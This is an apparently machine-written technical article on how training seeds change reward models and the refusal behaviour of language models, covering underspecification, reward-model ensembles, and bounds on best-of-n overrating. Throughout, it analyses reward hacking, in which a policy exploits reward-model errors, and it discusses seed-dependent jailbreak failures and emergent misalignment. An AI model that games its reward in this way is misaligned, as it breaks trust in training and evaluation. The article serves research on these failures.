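# How random seeds change reward models and the safety behaviour of fine-tuned language models

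## Seeds, reward models and underspecification

A random seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom number generator, which a computer program uses to make apparently random choices. Training a neural network involves many such choices, including the starting values of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the training examples. A program that reuses a seed makes the same choices again. Changing the seed changes those choices but not the data, the code or the objective.

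Two training runs that differ only in their seed can score almost the same on held-out data but behave differently on inputs that don't resemble the training data. Developers usually test on held-out data, which consists of examples that they set aside before training and that resemble the training examples. The seed often matters little on this test, and many developers ignore it. But the safety of a language model depends heavily on less familiar inputs, such as a harmful request disguised in an unusual way, or a response unlike any that human raters compared. The seed therefore matters both for reward models, which learn from human or machine judgements to score a response to a prompt, and for finished language models, whose refusals may depend on which run produced them.

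### From pretraining to fine-tuning

Developers make a chat assistant in stages, and each stage has its own use for a seed.

In pretraining, a network starts from random weights and learns to predict missing or upcoming text in a very large corpus, which produces a base model. The pretraining seed determines more than any later seed because nothing about the network except its architecture has been settled yet. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of Google's language model T5 at each of three sizes. Each copy's seed determined its initial weights and the sample of text it saw. In the models that Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the seed determined the initial weights and the order of the training text.

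In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, the developer continues training on prompts paired with good responses, so that the model learns to answer rather than just continue a text. The weights start from the base model, which leaves much less to chance. The fine-tuning seed, meaning the seed of this stage or any later one on a given base model, may set only the order of the examples, as it does for Chang and colleagues. If the developer uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, the seed also determines which parts are switched off. If the developer uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights, the seed also affects the starting values of those weights. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, used LoRA with no fixed seed and one run per condition. Its main result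 was a total collapse in every condition, which chance could hardly explain. But the study had no estimate of run-to-run variance, so small differences between conditions may reflect only random initialization.

### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

The third stage needs preference data. A rater, human or machine, sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks the better one. The developer then fine-tunes a pretrained model to give each response a score $r(x,y)$ that agrees with these choices. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

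$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In words: the chance that a rater prefers a response depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Write $y^+$ for the response the rater chose and $y^-$ for the one the rater rejected. Training minimizes

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

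where $D$ is the set of comparisons. The loss is large when the reward model gives a low probability to the choices that raters actually made.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward, and two reward models may have different levels for the same prompt. This is harmless for a single reward model, since adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the choice made by either of the two methods below. But it matters when taking the median or minimum of several reward models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the square of $r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)$, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

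At this stage the fine-tuning seed sets the order of the comparisons and the starting values of any new layer that turns the network's output into a score. The pretraining seed still has an effect because it shaped the base model's weights, and two reward models built on the same base model start from the same pretrained weights.

The reward model then serves to improve a policy, the language model whose responses it scores. The simplest method, best-of-n, leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps

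$$y^* = \underset{y_k \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x,y_k)$$

that is, the response with the highest score. A response can reach the top because it is good or because the reward model errs in its favour, and the rule cannot tell these apart. A larger $n$ gives the policy more chances at both.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the weights themselves. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, over many rounds. The objective is

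$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{sft}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, and $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. Training maximizes the policy's average score minus $\lambda$ times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$. This divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$. Best-of-n also departs from the starting policy, but its divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for $n = 16$ and grows slowly after that.

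The penalty is partly meant to limit reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors without a matching gain in true quality. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, it keeps the policy near its starting point but does not correct the reward model's errors, and it restrains the policy equally where the reward model is right. The reward model can be unreliable even near the starting point, because raters have usually compared responses written by a different model.

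A reinforcement-learning run uses its seed to order the prompts and to sample the policy's outputs during training. Because those outputs affect the weight updates, the randomness in sampling them counts as part of the fine-tuning seed, whereas sampling from a finished model does not.

### Decoding seeds and hardware

A finished model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The decoding seed determines the draws but doesn't change the model's weights. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so in theory the seed has no effect.

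Decoding seeds can change whether a model refuses a harmful prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four trained models, using five decoding seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model classified each response as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one classification over the 20 attempts. The "random seeds" in the paper's subtitle are all decoding seeds, so the result shows how consistently each trained model refuses. It doesn't show whether a second training run would have produced a model that refuses different prompts.

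Two runs can differ even when every seed is fixed, because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right and to 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into blocks and adds up the blocks, and the split depends on which routine the software selects. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes repeated runs on one device as typically deterministic in this respect, while two generations of GPU may use different routines and even round differently inside them.

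When a finished model answers many users at once, its responses to the same prompt vary mainly because the software groups requests into batches of different sizes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of a batch changes how the software splits the sums. The same prompt may therefore get a different response when more people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which also attributes the variation to batch size and rejects the more popular theory that it comes from the order in which a processor's cores finish.

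A rounding error usually matters little in a single response, but it can grow during training because each update starts from the weights left by the last one. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a result by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful seeding and deterministic settings make training repeatable on one platform and one software release, but generally not across different GPUs or versions. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model again from the same seed on other machines, and the resulting models failed on noticeably different prompts from the original. Changing the seed is a convenient way to get another run from the same recipe, but keeping it fixed does not make a single run any more typical.

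### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the standard explanation for why such trivial changes affect behaviour even when the models do equally well on the test. They call a pipeline (the whole procedure by which a developer trains and validates a predictor) underspecified if it could have produced many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. The training data and the objective determine what the predictor does on inputs like the held-out ones but leave much of its other behaviour open, and the seed is one of the things that determine it.

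The team built sets of models that differed too little to affect ordinary validation, then ran other tests on them. In one experiment, which D'Amour and Heller (2021) summarize in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, the team trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the same data with different seeds. The copies were practically equivalent on the standard ImageNet validation images. The team then tested them on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to the same kind of image. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than it had on clean images. A copy's result on one corruption was not a good guide to its result on another, so one could not pick the robust copy by testing a single corruption. The team found the same pattern in a medical system that reads retinal photographs,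 where the seed made more difference on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than one would expect from ordinary validation.

Underspecification is different from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned accidental features of its training examples and does worse on fresh examples of the same kind, which is the problem held-out data are meant to reveal. Underspecification doesn't show up in this test because the models in question score equally well on the held-out data. More held-out data of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of each model's score, but the models would still be tied.

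D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from structural mismatch between training and deployment. Suppose that raters consistently prefer longer answers, regardless of content. Any reward model that predicts these raters well will reward length, whatever its seed. Retraining with new seeds would show no disagreement, because the data clearly specify the wrong behaviour. Varying the seed can therefore reveal what the data leave open, but agreement between seeds does not prove that the models are right.

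A more practical problem is that measurement noise can be mistaken for an effect of training. If a model complies with each of 440 harmful requests with a probability of 75%, its overall compliance rate will vary between evaluations with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, even though its weights haven't changed. A study that evaluates each of two models only once could mistake this variation for an effect of training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured the two sources of variation separately. They ran one safety test five times on the same model, then fine-tuned five models that differed only in their seed and tested each. They also tested at temperature 0 and attributed any remaining variation to the training seed. This is nearly right, but Larsen still saw verdicts change on roughly 5% to 12%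 of prompts at temperature 0, some of it probably because of GPU arithmetic and some because of an inconsistent judge.

Models with similar average accuracy on held-out data can also disagree on individual examples. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across seeds. Yet a typical pair of runs gave different answers to about one question in twenty. This is a reason to compare models prompt by prompt in safety work. Two models with the same average refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests can have different refusal profiles, meaning the lists of their refusal rates on each request.

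Reward models are vulnerable to underspecification because their held-out test consists of comparisons like those they trained on, while optimization is meant to move the policy's responses away from that data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models are underspecified in this sense.

### Kinds of evidence

Given assumptions about rewards and policies, mathematical results can prove that a failure is possible or put a bound on it. For example, they can show how far optimization can go wrong when a reward model is accurate on average. Experiments are needed to find out whether such failures happen in practice.

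The most direct way to test how seeds affect reward models is to retrain the models with only the seed changed. Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned each of their five base models five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This design can separate disagreement due to the pretraining seed from disagreement due to the fine-tuning seed. Trials of ensembles test whether a policy hacks the combined score of several reward models less than it hacks the score of one. The members may come from base models with different pretraining seeds (a pretrain ensemble) or from one base model with different fine-tuning seeds (a finetune ensemble). In either case, averaging can cancel only the errors on which members differ, so the error common to all of them (the shared error) remains.

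In studies of refusals, repeating the same fine-tuning on the same base model shows whether the result is equally safe each time. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on two data sets, with five runs for each combination. This design cannot measure the effect of the base model's own seed, because all the runs on a base model share it. Measuring that effect requires repeated pretraining, which is far more expensive and, in studies of refusals, has so far been limited to small models. Chang and colleagues did three pretraining runs on each of 25 data sets and fine-tuned each resulting model with two seeds, which produced 150 models and allowed them to separate the effect of the data from that of the pretraining run.

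Emergent misalignment is broad misaligned behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tried to replicate it in 12 open models with two seeds each, and counted the effect as consistent only if it was significant on both. Two seeds can show that an effect is unreliable if their results differ, but even if they agree, a third might give a different result.

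## What mathematics says about reward-model disagreement and optimization

Preference data determine only the differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes this as a limit on identifiability, meaning what the data can determine. Two different reward models can therefore fit the same data equally well. The difference between them sometimes has no effect on a policy, but in other cases it determines what the policy learns to do.

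### The free constant

Write $C(x)$ for the amount that one can add to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt $x$ without changing the training loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that the best policy under the KL penalty doesn't change either. That policy has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}}$$

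Adding $C(x)$ multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{C(x)/\lambda}$, which cancels.

Suppose an ensemble has three reward models whose scores on some prompt lie around levels of −10, 0 and +10, with each model's scores staying within 4 points of its own level. For every response, the minimum score then comes from the model at −10 and the median from the model at 0. A developer who takes the minimum is therefore using only one of the three models, selected by an accident of training. On the next prompt, the levels may fall in a different order. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore call the median and the minimum meaningless when members have different values of $C(x)$. Taking the mean avoids this problem because the levels average to a constant, which doesn't change which response scores highest. The levels can still affect the ranking if the developer subtracts the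 standard deviation across members from the mean, because the gaps between levels affect the standard deviation differently for each response.

With the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues add, training minimizes

$$L(r)+\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Adding $C(x)$ to both scores shifts their sum by $2C(x)$, so exactly one value of $C(x)$ makes the penalty smallest. It is the value at which the sums for that prompt average zero. If a prompt has a single comparison and the two scores differ by 2, they end up at +1 and −1. The penalty doesn't act on the gap itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, regularize the square of each score instead, which does affect the gap, because $a^2+b^2=\tfrac12(a+b)^2+\tfrac12(a-b)^2$.

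The penalty fixes the level only on prompts in the training data. On a new prompt, the level depends on how the network generalizes, so two members will have similar levels only if they generalize similarly. The level is not arbitrary in reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as ratings of toxicity or factuality, because each label fixes it directly.

### Responses that the data leave open

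The constant is a nuisance with a known cure. A more serious freedom concerns responses unlike those that raters compared. To see where it comes from, follow Liu and colleagues in treating the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(x,y)=\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a prompt and response (768 in the smallest T5 model that Eisenstein and colleagues used), and $\theta$ is a list of weights. The loss then depends on $\theta$ only through the differences $\theta^{\top}[\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)]$. Moving $\theta$ in a direction that changes none of these differences leaves the loss unchanged, so fitting cannot determine the component of $\theta$ in that direction.

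Suppose one feature records whether a response is in verse, and no pair in the training data compares verse with prose. If the features are held fixed, every gradient of the plain Bradley-Terry loss is a combination of the feature differences in the data, which are all zero for the verse feature. Its weight therefore keeps the initial value set by the seed. A policy that starts writing in verse would get a bonus under one seed and a penalty under another, even though the two reward models agree on every comparison in the held-out set. Real reward models are more complicated, because training changes the features as well as the weights, and few features are identical within every pair.

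Most directions are neither fixed nor free, and statistics has a measure for what lies between. In this linear model, the information that a comparison adds about $\theta$ is

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in features and $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers one response to the other. An even contest has $p(1-p)=0.25$. When one response wins 99% of the time the factor is about 0.01, so it takes some 25 such comparisons to match a single even one with the same difference in features. A large data set made up mostly of obvious choices can leave a reward model quite uncertain.

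The features come from the base model, so changing the pretraining seed changes the $\phi$ that a reward model starts from. Some methods calculate a set of plausible rewards and optimize for the worst of them. Eisenstein and colleagues object that these methods account for the finite number of comparisons but not for the representations that pretraining happened to produce.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what even infinite data would leave undetermined about a reward function. They consider a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and collects a reward $R$ at each step, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. A trajectory's return is the discounted sum of its rewards. A rater chooses between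 trajectories by the Bradley-Terry rule, applied to their returns.

Unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories provably determine the reward except for two changes. One adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that has the same value $k$ at every starting state. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, all the $\Phi$ terms cancel except the first, so every trajectory's return changes by $-k$. This is the multi-step version of the free constant. The other change gives arbitrary rewards to steps that no trajectory can reach.

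Neither change matters if the developer wants the best policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues count ambiguity as a problem only if rewards that fit the data equally well would lead to different outcomes in the intended use. By this standard, most of the data sources they studied are good enough for computing an optimal policy. Comparisons by a rater who never makes mistakes are an exception, because they reveal only the order of the rater's preferences. If the rater always prefers A to B and B to C, we still don't know whether B is better than a coin flip between A and C, and the best policy in an environment with randomness may depend on that. If a rater errs more often when the returns are close, we can infer from the error rate how far apart they are.

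The theorem is less of a concern for language models because they give some probability, however small, to almost any text, so hardly any response is strictly unreachable. If raters chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons covering all of these texts would leave only $C(x)$ undetermined. Real reward models disagree on strange responses because their finite data sets contain few or no examples of them. Skalse and colleagues list finite data, along with raters who don't choose as the model assumes, among the things their theorems leave out. Their remark about learning a reward in one environment and using it in another is closer to practice. If the two have very different reachable states, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally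 well. When solutions are tied, the seed can help determine which one training reaches.

### Low error and high regret

A developer could reply that a reward model with a very small error ought to be safe whatever its seed. To test the reply one needs a measure of what a policy loses. Write $q(x,y)$ for the true quality of a response and $J_q(\pi)$ for the average true quality of a policy's responses. Wen and colleagues define the regret of a policy as

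$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi'}J_q(\pi')-J_q(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'}J_q(\pi')-\min_{\pi'}J_q(\pi')}$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy. A regret of 0 means that the policy is as good as any within this distance, and a regret of 1 means that it is as bad as any. They adapted the definition from earlier work on Markov decision processes, including that of Fluri and colleagues (2024), *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

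A reward model with small average error can still lead to large regret. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is worthless, and that the reward model overrates it by 100 points but scores every other response correctly, at 50 or below. Its average error is 0.01, and a held-out test would almost certainly miss the fault. A policy that maximizes this reward without constraint will write the worthless response every time. Under best-of-n sampling, the chance of selecting it grows with n, from 0.16% with 16 samples to 63% with 10,000.

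In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n can achieve optimal performance if the starting policy meets a strict condition on how well it covers good responses and the developer picks the ideal $n$. They also prove that it suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large. Liu and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to optimization moving responses away from the reward model's training data.

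There is a positive result too, and its proof is short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average absolute error on the data. Suppose that a developer considers only policies that make no response more than $c$ times as likely as it is in the data. The average error on the responses of any such policy is then at most $c\varepsilon$. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest average score among these policies and $\pi^*$ has the highest average quality,

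$$J_q(\pi^*)-J_q(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[J_r(\pi^*)+c\varepsilon\big]-\big[J_r(\hat\pi)-c\varepsilon\big]\;\le\;2c\varepsilon$$

The last step holds because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ under $r$. A sufficiently accurate reward model is safe for a fixed $c$, but for any fixed $\varepsilon$, however small, the guarantee becomes worthless when $c$ is large enough. In the example above, the policy that always writes the bad response has $c=10{,}000$.

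In this literature, pessimism means judging a policy by a low estimate of its reward among those that fit the data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives a proof using a toy problem with four actions, in which the chance result of a single comparison can lead an ordinary maximum-likelihood reward model to favour a wrong action. The expected loss stays above 0.1, whereas the pessimistic version has vanishing error. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives a similar guarantee that the resulting policy performs comparably to any policy, within a certain class, that the data cover. The data therefore need to cover one good policy, but not every policy that optimization might find. The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and is among the functions the reward model can represent. Taking the minimum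 over five seeds is a crude form of pessimism, since five trained models are a small sample of all the rewards that fit the data.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how often anything similar happens. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies. Across these pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and the share of the achievable improvement delivered was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies with quite different regret. All ten shared a base model and differed by design in their labels, so the experiment is evidence about the gap between accuracy and regret but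 provides little evidence about seeds.

### Shared and member-specific error

An ensemble is meant to help with exactly the errors that a held-out test misses. How much it can help depends on how far its members make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the most direct treatment. They write the score of member $j$, after putting all members on a common scale, as

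$$r_j(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_j(x)+e_j(x,y)$$

The offset $b_j(x)$ depends only on the prompt, like $C(x)$, and has no effect on which response has the highest average score. The error $e_j$ varies from response to response and averages zero over the responses that the policy might write. In the simplest case it has two independent parts:

$$e_j(x,y)=g(x,y)+u_j(x,y)$$

The shared error $g$ is the same for every member, and $u_j$ belongs to member $j$ alone. Averaging over $J$ members keeps all of $g$ and cancels much of the rest:

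$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(g)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Disagreement behaves in the opposite way. Define it as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Since $g$ raises or lowers all the scores together, it drops out, and if the members also have the same offset, the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Averaging the reward models in an ensemble therefore reduces only the part of the error that makes them disagree. The error they all share remains, and measuring their disagreement cannot detect it.

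A more general form needs only the variance $s^2$ of each member's error and the average correlation $\kappa$ between the errors of two members. (In the simple case, $\kappa$ is $\mathrm{Var}(g)/s^2$.) The variance of the average is a sum of $J^2$ terms divided by $J^2$. Of these terms, $J$ are variances equal to $s^2$, and the other $J(J-1)$ are covariances that average $\kappa s^2$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{Js^2+J(J-1)\kappa s^2}{J^2}=s^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\kappa\right)$$

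Dividing $s^2$ by this variance gives the effective size of the ensemble,

$$J_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\kappa}$$

which is the number of members with unrelated errors whose average would be equally accurate. Afrin and Shihab do not claim the formula as their own. It is the design effect from survey sampling, which Kish described in 1965, and the intuition carries over: interviewing a fifth member of the same household adds less than interviewing a stranger. When $\kappa$ is positive, the effective size can never exceed $1/\kappa$. At a correlation of 0.8, an ensemble of a thousand reward models has an effective size of less than 1.25.

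### What a search can exploit

Best-of-n selects an extreme response rather than the typical one that variance describes. Suppose the policy generates $K$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score. Let $z_k$ be the error in the average score of response $k$. Apart from the constant offset, the selected response is overrated by at most $\max_k z_k$, so it is enough to bound that maximum.

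The bound needs an assumption about how often large errors occur. Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. For the average score this requires that, for every $\lambda$ (here an arbitrary number, no longer the weight on the KL penalty),

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k}\le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

For normal errors $v$ is just the variance. For any $\lambda>0$, the exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, which gives

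$$\mathbb{E}\max_k z_k\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k}\;\le\;\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the $K$ responses, is at most twice this amount. Quality is lost only when the winner is overrated relative to the best response. In the worst case, the winner has the largest positive error and the best response has the largest negative one. The bound holds even if the $K$ errors are not independent.

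The bound grows slowly with the number of responses sampled. Going from 64 responses to 4,096 doubles $\log K$ and raises the bound by 41%. But this slow growth depends entirely on the assumption about tails. The reward model described earlier, which overrates one response in 10,000 by 100 points, has an error variance of about 1. With $v=1$ and $K=10{,}000$, the formula gives 4.3, but the expected maximum error is about 63. Knowing the variance of an ensemble's errors is therefore not enough to apply the theorem, as Afrin and Shihab note.

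The bound also extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided that each new response meets the same condition on its error given everything that came before. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition, because each update moves the policy towards responses that the reward models score highly, and these may be the ones they score wrongly. The theorem therefore applies much better to best-of-n than to a policy in training.

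### A worked example

Suppose five reward models ($J=5$) have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1 ($s=1$), and the policy writes 64 responses ($K=64$, so $\log K\approx4.16$). If the average correlation between the models' errors is 0.2 ($\kappa=0.2$), the variance of their average error is $0.2+0.8/5=0.36$ and the bound is $\sqrt{2\times0.36\times4.16}\approx1.73$. The table compares this case with a correlation of 0.8 and with a single reward model. Expected disagreement is $s^2(1-\kappa)(J-1)/J$.

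| | One model | Five models, correlation 0.2 | Five models, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the error in the score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Effective ensemble size | 1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Expected disagreement | – | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Bound on expected overrating | 2.88 | 1.73 | 2.64 |

A developer who looked only at disagreement would choose the ensemble with correlation 0.8, because its members disagree a quarter as much as those of the ensemble with correlation 0.2. But its bound is about 50% higher, close to that of a single model. Adding members would hardly help, since even an infinite ensemble has a bound of 2.58 at this correlation, compared with 1.29 at a correlation of 0.2.

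The actual overrating may be far lower than these bounds. If the true qualities of the 64 responses are also normal with variance 1, and all qualities and errors are independent, the expected overrating of the selected response is about 0.72 with correlation 0.2, 1.45 with correlation 0.8, and 1.66 with a single model. These figures are lower than the bounds because the selected response usually scores highest partly because of its real quality. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 doubles the expected overrating but raises the bound by only half, so the ratio of two bounds does not give the ratio of the risks.

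Afrin and Shihab found similar gaps when they simulated normal errors for 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of responses. The largest error among the candidates averaged at most 79% of its bound. The overrating of the selected response reached at most 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality reached at most 12% of its bound. The simulation satisfied the theorem's assumptions by construction, so it checks the algebra and shows how loose the bounds can be, but it cannot show that the errors of real reward models resemble the simulated ones.

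### What the scores cannot reveal

The example took the correlation as known. In practice a developer sees only scores, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared error. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the policy's responses to a prompt, and replace

$$q\;\to\;q+h,\qquad e_j\;\to\;e_j-h$$

Every score $r_j$ and every measure of disagreement is unchanged. If all five reward models give extra points to long answers, long answers may really be better, or all five models may overrate them. The ensemble alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Eisenstein and colleagues found reward hacks that every member of an ensemble rewarded.

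Disagreement is the only available measurement, and a low value is compatible with both a good ensemble and a nearly useless one. The disagreement of 0.16 in the table arose from a shared error with variance 0.8 and member-specific errors with variance 0.2. Without the shared error, the disagreement would still be 0.16, but the error variance of the average score would be only 0.04 and the bound would fall from 2.64 to 0.58.

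Telling them apart requires either further assumptions about how the errors arise or evidence of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings, a test that checks the answer, or a stronger reward model. The outside measure also has errors. If a developer estimates each member's error by subtracting a noisy measure of quality from its score, the same noise enters every estimate and looks just like an error that all members share. Noise with variance $\tau^2$ adds $\tau^2$ to the estimated variance of the average score's error and leaves disagreement unchanged. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, Afrin and Shihab got an estimate of 1.626 using a measure whose noise had variance 1.

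Using two outside measures can remove this bias. The developer estimates the errors separately with each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates, which cancels independent noise. In the same simulation, this gave 0.623. The method works only if the errors of the two measures are unrelated to each other and to those of the ensemble. Two language models from different companies may not meet that condition, so a better pair would be a model's judgement and an exact check, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem.

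## Reward models retrained with only the seed changed

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on how far reward models disagree when only the seed changes. They used a nested design with five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task and size

The team pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The models learned to restore passages removed from texts in C4, a large collection of web pages. No run covered the whole collection, so each model was trained on a different sample of it. The design therefore measures the combined effect of different samples and different initial weights, and can't separate the two.

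The design produced 225 reward models across three tasks, 25 for each task and size. In TL;DR, the reward models learn from people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In Helpfulness, they learn from comparisons of an assistant's possible replies in a conversation. The team used half of the 44,000 examples in the Helpfulness data set for the reward models and half for the policy. In XSum/NLI, the goal is to write summaries that stay faithful to their source, and the reward model is a classifier that learns to predict whether one text supports another from examples labelled individually.

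On held-out data, the 25 models in each group did almost equally well. At the XL size, their accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. On XSum/NLI, the averages were 86.7%, 88.3% and 91.3% from the smallest size to the largest, and the standard deviation was never above 1.2 points. Size made a bigger difference than the seed, with TL;DR accuracy rising 5.6 points from base to XL. The reported spread may be a slight underestimate, because the team used the same validation data to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep.

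Two models that are each right on 71.4% of the pairs could, in principle, still disagree on as many as 57% of them. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore measured directly how much the models agree about responses written by a policy.

### How other reward models score the winner

One test uses best-of-n sampling. A supervised fine-tuned policy generates up to 64 summaries of a Reddit post, or up to 32 replies in a conversation. One reward model selects the output it scores highest, and the other reward models of the same size then score that output.

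At the XL size on TL;DR, a single summary had an average score of 0.67. The best of 64 averaged 2.88 according to the reward model that selected it, 2.63 according to reward models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 according to those from other pretraining runs. Some drop is inevitable, because the summary a model scores highest is partly a product of that model's own errors. The drop was smaller for models from the same pretraining run because they shared some of those errors, although both groups had practically the same accuracy and were trained on the same comparisons.

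Scores from models of different sizes are not on the same scale, so it helps to express the gain in the judges' scores as a share of the gain in the picker's. Choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the picker's score by 2.21 points. It raised the scores of judges from other pretraining runs by 1.68 points, or 76% as much. The share is also 76% when the picker chooses between only two summaries. As $n$ grows, the gap between the two gains widens from 0.15 to 0.53 points but remains about a quarter of the picker's gain. The true gain may be smaller than the judges' scores indicate, because the judges may share some errors with the picker.

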